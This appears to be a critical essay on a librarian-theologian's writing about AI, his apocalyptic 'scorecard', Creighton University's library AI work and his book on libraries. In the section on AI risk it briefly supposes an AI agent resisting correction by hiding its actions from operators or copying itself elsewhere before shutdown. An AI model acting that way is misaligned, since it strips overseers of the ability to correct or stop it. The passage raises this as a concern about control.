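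Readers without his faith can still accept much of this, including the claim that some powers make people comfortable at the expense of others and call the arrangement peace. Paulus cites Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*, on how software can reinforce racism, as an example of the ethical commitments he finds in Revelation. Readers without his faith can also agree that many predictions about AI resemble religious ones. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes a dream in which technology repairs a broken world and frees the mind from the body.

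In the lecture, Paulus says that the Apocalypse can help people to judge technologies by an ethical minimum, to resist unjust systems, and to imagine a better world that is already emerging. He calls the third the most important, but people who don't share his faith cannot accept that this world is emerging and can only wish for it. He comes closest to addressing this in his interview with AI and Faith, where he says that a pluralistic society needs to agree on the kind of world it wants, and that faith traditions have wisdom to offer. In his abstract for *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination* (2023), he makes a similar concession to a wider audience by writing that AI may "help us create a better world", whereas the lecture's abstract described it as taking part in new creation. The new wording still doesn't give unbelievers his grounds for expecting a better world.

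### The apocalyptic scorecard

Paulus ends the lecture with what he calls "something like an apocalyptic scorecard", a set of questions to ask about a real or imagined AI system:

- **Reflective attention:** What ultimate hopes and goals lie behind the system? Did a wide range of people help to set them, and can people keep questioning and refining them?
- **Structural agency:** How does the system use collective action to reach shared goals? Do people keep adjusting it so that it strengthens human agency?
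- **Knowledge augmentation:** Are people learning more and seeking greater wisdom, and does the AI support them?
- **Ethical foundation:** Does the system advance justice and peace?
- **Reformation:** What practices help people to shape their own attention and agency alongside the system? If it fails, how can they reject, reform or resist it?

He applies it to *AI 2041*, a 2021 book in which the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee and the novelist Chen Qiufan imagine the near future in ten stories. Lee concludes that AI will bring great wealth and free people from routine work, and that in every story the good outcome depends on human qualities such as a sense of justice and "faith in human agency".

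Paulus concentrates on the first three questions. On attention, he finds that the characters reflect alone, if at all, and that AI mostly hinders them. An insurance app steers one of them away from a boy it has rated too risky using biased data, and deepfakes trap another. On agency, he finds that people hand over more and more of their work and struggle to find dignity in what remains, yet have no shared institutions for thinking about what is happening to them. One story ends with a scientist using autonomous weapons against civilisation. Paulus compares these conditions to Babel.

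On knowledge, Paulus observes that there are no libraries in *AI 2041*, where printed books become important only after the digital world collapses. He finds most hope in a story about estranged twins, each with a personal AI. One twin compares them to two frogs, each at the bottom of its own well and seeing a small piece of sky. The twins see more once they combine their views and their AIs, and Paulus wants institutions that would do the same for a whole society.

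This works well as criticism of Lee, who credits human agency with the happy endings but doesn't explain what would sustain it. The missing libraries are weaker evidence, since short stories leave out most institutions. Fiction is also an easy test for the scorecard, because a critic can read everything that happens in a story. To use it on a company's hiring software, an assessor would need records that the company may refuse to release. The scorecard also has no scores, so two people could answer all five questions honestly and still disagree about whether to use the software.

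### AI risk and the problem of correction

Paulus gave his plainest account of AI risk in the 2024 essay. He had submitted the book before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time the book appeared, he wrote, almost everyone was having the conversations he had hoped for. He asked readers to avoid both "utopian optimism (AI will save us!)" and "dystopian pessimism (AI will destroy us!)". He worries about biased data, surveillance, exploitation, algorithms that nobody can explain, the capture of people's attention and the outsourcing of human agency. He sees reason to hope for progress because many different people and organisations are working on these problems.

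Calling both views extremes does not show that either is wrong, and many people who fear a catastrophe do not think it certain. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty is neither a utopian nor a doomsayer by Paulus's definition, and would still want to know how to lower it. The lecture offers little help with that. Paulus mentions the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk mainly to report that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found them surprising. He then imagines his robot vacuum deciding to eliminate his dog for making too much mess, and bets on the dog. The joke is fair for a vacuum cleaner, but it depends on the machine being weak.

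He does take seriously one kind of uncontrollable system, the kind people depend on too much to stop. He opens the lecture with Karel Čapek, whose 1921 play introduced the word "robot". Čapek complained that mass production was ruining lives but had escaped human control, because so many livelihoods depended on it that nobody dared to stop it. Amazon's warehouses raise a similar difficulty, and the scorecard suits them because workers, customers and legislators can ask whom the system serves and press for changes, even if success takes years.

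The fifth question is how people can reject, reform or resist a system after it fails, which assumes that they still can. An AI agent that actively resisted correction might make this impossible, for example by hiding its actions from its operators or copying itself to other computers before they could shut it down. Ron Cole-Turner, a retired professor at the seminary where Paulus took his doctorate, sounds more worried about this than Paulus does. In an endorsement on Logos Bible Software's page for *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, he calls AI a "runaway" and hopes that "perhaps, just perhaps" people will learn to control it.

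Paulus's texts contain two possible replies. He argues against Ellul that a greater agency, both divine and human, can disrupt autonomous systems. That may comfort a believer, but it doesn't help an engineer check whether a system can be shut down. The second question on the scorecard is more useful, because a system that people cannot adjust would fail it. But people would have to ask that question before they start using the system, and Paulus does not say what evidence should satisfy them.

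## Creighton University and a book on libraries and AI, 2024 to 2026

Paulus became University Librarian at Creighton on 1 July 2024. The university's announcement omits the year, but it mentions his twenty years of library work, which began in 2004, and he was in the post by November 2024. According to the university, the provost, Mardell Wilson, welcomed him for his work with new technologies such as AI and his interest in how libraries can transform education and scholarship.

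Paulus had trained at Presbyterian seminaries and worked for a Free Methodist university. Creighton follows the tradition of the Jesuits, a Catholic order whose schools teach "discernment", the practice of reflecting carefully before making a choice. Discernment is similar to what Paulus had been calling digital wisdom. When he took over the libraries, Creighton had just finished several renovations at its main library in Omaha, merged the health sciences library into it, and extended its online chat with librarians to 24 hours a day.

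### What his colleagues had begun

Creighton's librarians had started working on AI about a year and a half before Paulus arrived. In *Gen AI*, Carmichael (2025), a research librarian there, dates their official interest to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. She and her colleagues went to workshops, tracked down citations that chatbots had made up, tried ways of covering the new tools in their classes, and put together an online guide to AI. The guide was the libraries' fourth most popular in 2025, although its roughly 1,184 visits over about a year average only about a hundred a month.

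Carmichael writes that having Paulus, a director with a "research passion" for AI and ethics, allowed the libraries to become the place where people from across the campus met and kept track of each other's projects. Paulus also leads the libraries' emerging technologies initiative, which received $250,000 from Google's philanthropic arm in November 2024 (Mertes, 2024, *Google.org invests in AI learning at Creighton*). The initiative is based in the main library, in a space that opened in 2021 as the IDEAHub, and includes virtual reality and a makerspace as well as AI.

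The librarians used the grant to test three AI research assistants in the autumn of 2024, according to *Generative AI as a Disruptor* (2025). They split into three teams, each of which learned one tool and taught it to the others. Scopus AI was good at finding trends and gaps in a field, but it produced irrelevant references, which the team noticed when they ran the same searches in the ordinary Scopus database. Keenious, which recommends papers, turned up extra material for systematic reviews, though the librarians doubted that undergraduates could use it well. Scite sorts citations by whether the later paper supports the earlier one, contradicts it or does neither. The team liked it but found it hard to learn. Professors got access in April 2025 and students that autumn.

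Other people at Creighton have done much of the teaching. Creighton University's *Creighton at the forefront of AI education for all undergraduates* credits Guy McHendry, who directs the core curriculum, and the faculty with adding AI to the courses every undergraduate takes. In one history course, students use AI to fabricate photographs and documents to support a hoax, which teaches them how to examine a real source. The librarians contributed an online module on how large language models work.

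Creighton's librarians would like to do more. Yvonne Dooley, the head of research and instruction, tells the student newspaper, The Creightonian, that the hardest part is getting professors "to let us in those classrooms" (*Creighton libraries lead AI literacy*). Wymer (2026) also acknowledges, in the summary of a conference session on the libraries' work, that faculty engagement "has varied."

The project most clearly Paulus's own is a Jesuit AI ethics framework, which he was still developing in 2025. According to Carmichael, it draws on Catholic social teaching and on *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's letter on the environment, and much of it will deal with the privacy of patients and students. This focus on privacy is more specific than the questions in his 2023 scorecard. For example, nursing students need to know whether they may paste a patient's notes into a chatbot.

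### Thirty-six short essays

*Hope in the Library* collects 36 essays by Paulus. Most are three to five pages long, which is enough to explain an idea but leaves little room for answering objections. Bloomsbury published the book in February 2026, and Paulus was scheduled to give an online talk about it on February 10, according to the State Library of Kansas' *Hope in the Library* (2026). He told Hays that he chose essays because some readers would want only the history of libraries, or only their imagined futures, and because several of his ideas could stand alone. The publisher's description on Indigo's *Hope in the Library* page compares the essays to library books that readers can take down in any order.

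The three main parts have ten essays each and correspond to three roles that Paulus thinks libraries have always had. The first is the archive, a source of memory and understanding. His essays on it cover the beginnings of human attention, the first cities, books and libraries, and the industrial age.

*Memory Without Origin*, a November 2026 article by the librarian Leo Lo, shows why this role matters more now. Lo (2026) accepts that AI can help more people discover what a university holds, but warns of problems when they cannot trace an answer, even a correct one, back to the evidence. Suppose a chatbot tells a student what the missionary Henry Spalding thought of a neighbour. To judge the answer, she needs to find the letter it came from, which she can do only if an archivist kept and described it, as Paulus once did with the Spalding papers at Whitman.

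The second role is as a **site of imagination**. Paulus discusses libraries in fiction and in visions of the future, drawing on writers such as Mary Shelley, Ursula K. Le Guin and Jorge Luis Borges. In one Borges story, a library holds every possible book, but nearly all of them are gibberish and readers despair of finding the ones they need. The essay "Library 2041" seems to return to *AI 2041*, the story collection whose lack of libraries Paulus had noticed. This is the least distinctive of the three roles, since people can also find hopeful stories in a bookshop or a cinema.

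Paulus's third claim is that libraries are **structures for agency**, places that help people direct their own attention and act on their own intentions. For example, if a student asks a chatbot for five articles on sleep, it gives her five articles, but a librarian might ask what she wants to find out, which might help her form a better question.

The three roles correspond closely to Kant's questions about knowledge, hope and action. Paulus had used these questions in the 2019 framework and applied them to libraries during the pandemic in *Postdigital Librarianship* (2021).

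### Information, automation and virtue

Paulus told Hays that the book contains his own definition of a library. He had come close to one in *Revisiting the Meaning of the City and the Library* (Paulus, 2023), a paper for a conference on AI and virtue, where he wrote that libraries "augment human intelligence through technological systems as well as related formative practices." A catalogue is one such system, and learning to search it, compare the results and doubt some of them is a formative practice because it changes the person who does it. By this standard, neither a search engine alone nor a building full of books that nobody is taught to use is a complete library.

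His "information, automation, and virtue framework" builds on the same pairing. Libraries deal in information, and machines now process much of it automatically. Virtue, in the old philosophical sense, is a good character trait that people acquire by practice, such as patience or honesty. He thinks that people should design new habits to go with each new process, so that they can understand AI, criticise it and work with it. For example, if a library installs a tool that summarises ten articles at once, the matching habit might be to open two of the articles and check the summary against them.

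The framework helps with a difficulty in how Paulus and his publisher present the book. They call libraries a counterbalance to "impersonal and automated systems", but libraries are full of such systems. Paulus (2021) pointed out in *The Augmented Library* that libraries took up automated information processing more than fifty years ago. If the counterbalance lies in the habits that librarians teach, libraries can automate a great deal without losing it, but it then depends on whether people pick up those habits. Paulus's case for this is mostly historical, as it was in 2019. A librarian defending a budget would also want to know whether students who take the classes check more summaries than students who don't.

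### What he kept from the 2023 book

Much of the material is familiar. The opening essays of the archive section follow the order of the information revolutions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*. One essay covers the apocalyptic imagination and another covers the archival cycle.

Paulus's grounds for hope have changed, however. In his 2024 essay, he tied his highest hope for AI to God's work of new creation. When Hays asked what readers should take away from the new book, Paulus said they should have hope for themselves, their societies, their species, their world and "the institution that can improve all of these: the library." The publisher's description doesn't mention religion.

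This makes the argument accessible to readers who don't share his faith and gives them evidence they can examine. Libraries have survived the printing press and the internet because librarians changed how they worked. But this history leaves out the libraries that failed. AI also differs from the earlier technologies because it can answer a reader's question and recommend what to read next, which a printing press could not do. The history shows that librarians adapt well to new ways of storing and finding information, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep their place when a machine can do part of their job.

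### Librarians who would rather refuse

The book seems to have drawn little independent comment by December 2026, apart from a *Book Review* in the *Journal of Librarianship and Information Science*. But many librarians are much less hopeful about AI than Paulus, and some have organised against it.

The Library Freedom Project, a group that campaigns on privacy, wrote its *Critical AI in Higher Education Toolkit* (2026) for "AI skeptics and refusers". The toolkit describes AI as a political project of the largest technology companies as well as a set of tools. The group objects that database vendors add AI assistants with little warning, that companies collect students' data, and that administrators push AI onto campuses without consulting the people who will have to work with it. It also says that AI literacy classes often teach students to use a product but say little about its limits or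 costs. It advises readers to find out who makes the decisions, use union contracts, and start with something small, such as getting the assistant in one database turned off.

Some of this applies to Creighton. Google paid for part of the libraries' work on AI, and the librarians have planned a conference with Google on the future of work. Scopus AI had such a prominent place on the search page that Carmichael expected students to find it before the librarians could introduce it. But none of the three tools the librarians tested is Google's, and they published the faults they found. The Library Freedom Project asks library workers to oppose embedded tools unless there is an agreed way to assess them, and Creighton's teams made a serious start on that.

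The toolkit's claim that AI performs poorly at many tasks weakens with each new generation of models. Its arguments about privacy and who decides don't depend on that claim and are harder for Paulus to answer. He favours "proactive design", but a librarian whose vendor has switched on an assistant overnight had no part in designing it, so refusing may be the only way she can influence it.

Paulus and Courtney Dalton also differ over how to talk about computers. In a *Special Forum* for theological librarians, Dalton takes up the linguist Emily Bender's objection to the "computational metaphor", the habit of talking about computers as if they were minds and minds as if they were computers. Dalton wants librarians to resist this habit because it dehumanises people, and suggests virtue as a guide. Paulus also appeals to virtue, but he writes of "artificial agents" and of a world people are redesigning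 for them. He can reply that agency, as he defines it, does not require a mind, but a student who hears the word "agent" may well imagine something with intentions of its own.

### Work, a lecture and a new institute

Paulus writes in *Hope in the Library* that as AI changes people's jobs, librarians can provide career resources, help students work out what they are called to do, and teach the skills and ethical questions that matter across professions. He told Hays that he kept thinking about this after submitting the manuscript, because librarians have to prepare themselves as well as everyone else. His next book project, "A PARADIGM for the Future of Work", is a framework for creating meaningful work with AI. He looked to Revelation for an answer when he wrote about the subject in his 2022 chapter on automation, but he now starts from his own profession's experience of managing change.

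The Creightonian reported in April 2026 that Paulus's scholarship and a campus lecture, "The Place of AI in a Hope-Filled Future", had helped shape the university's discussions of AI. None of the librarians it quotes mentions the lecture, so the lecture's influence is hard to judge.

Later in 2026 Creighton named Paulus executive director of a new Institute for Adaptive Intelligence, which it planned to launch that autumn. The university says the institute will promote good practice with new technologies, support courses and staff training across departments, look for research opportunities and run public programmes. It is also meant to prepare students for "careers not yet fully imagined" by connecting coursework and research with practical experience. Most of this would extend the libraries' existing work to the whole university.

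By early December 2026, Creighton does not appear to have reported an opening, a budget or a first project for its institute. The Library Freedom Project advises readers to look closely at new campus AI centres. It cites a $55 million centre at Binghamton University in New York, which has "responsibility" in its name but, in the group's view, no clear plan for dealing with AI's harms. Creighton's institute has ethics among its aims, but it will be easier to assess once it has published something, such as Paulus's ethics framework.

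### The Pope's letter and the question of control

Paulus was using his new title by September, when he was due to moderate a public discussion of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, or major teaching letter. The Pope published it in May 2026, and it is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In Creighton University's *Conversation on ‘Magnifica Humanitas’ with Sam Sawyer, SJ*, Paulus praises the letter as comprehensive, critical, constructive and, "most importantly", humanistic. He hopes it will help people to become "wise architects of hope", a phrase from the letter.

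He does not appear to have commented publicly in 2025 or 2026 on advanced AI escaping human control, or on how governments should regulate it. His closest remark came in November 2024, when he told Mertes that Creighton's students would learn how public policy can shape the future uses of AI, but did not say which policies he favoured.

The encyclical does touch on control. In a passage quoted in Xavier University's *The Loop*, Leo writes that human intelligence will always guide technical innovations and determine "their use and limits." Few people would disagree that this should happen, and teaching students to question AI may help bring it about. Whether it will happen is much less certain, because people can set limits on a system only while they can enforce them.
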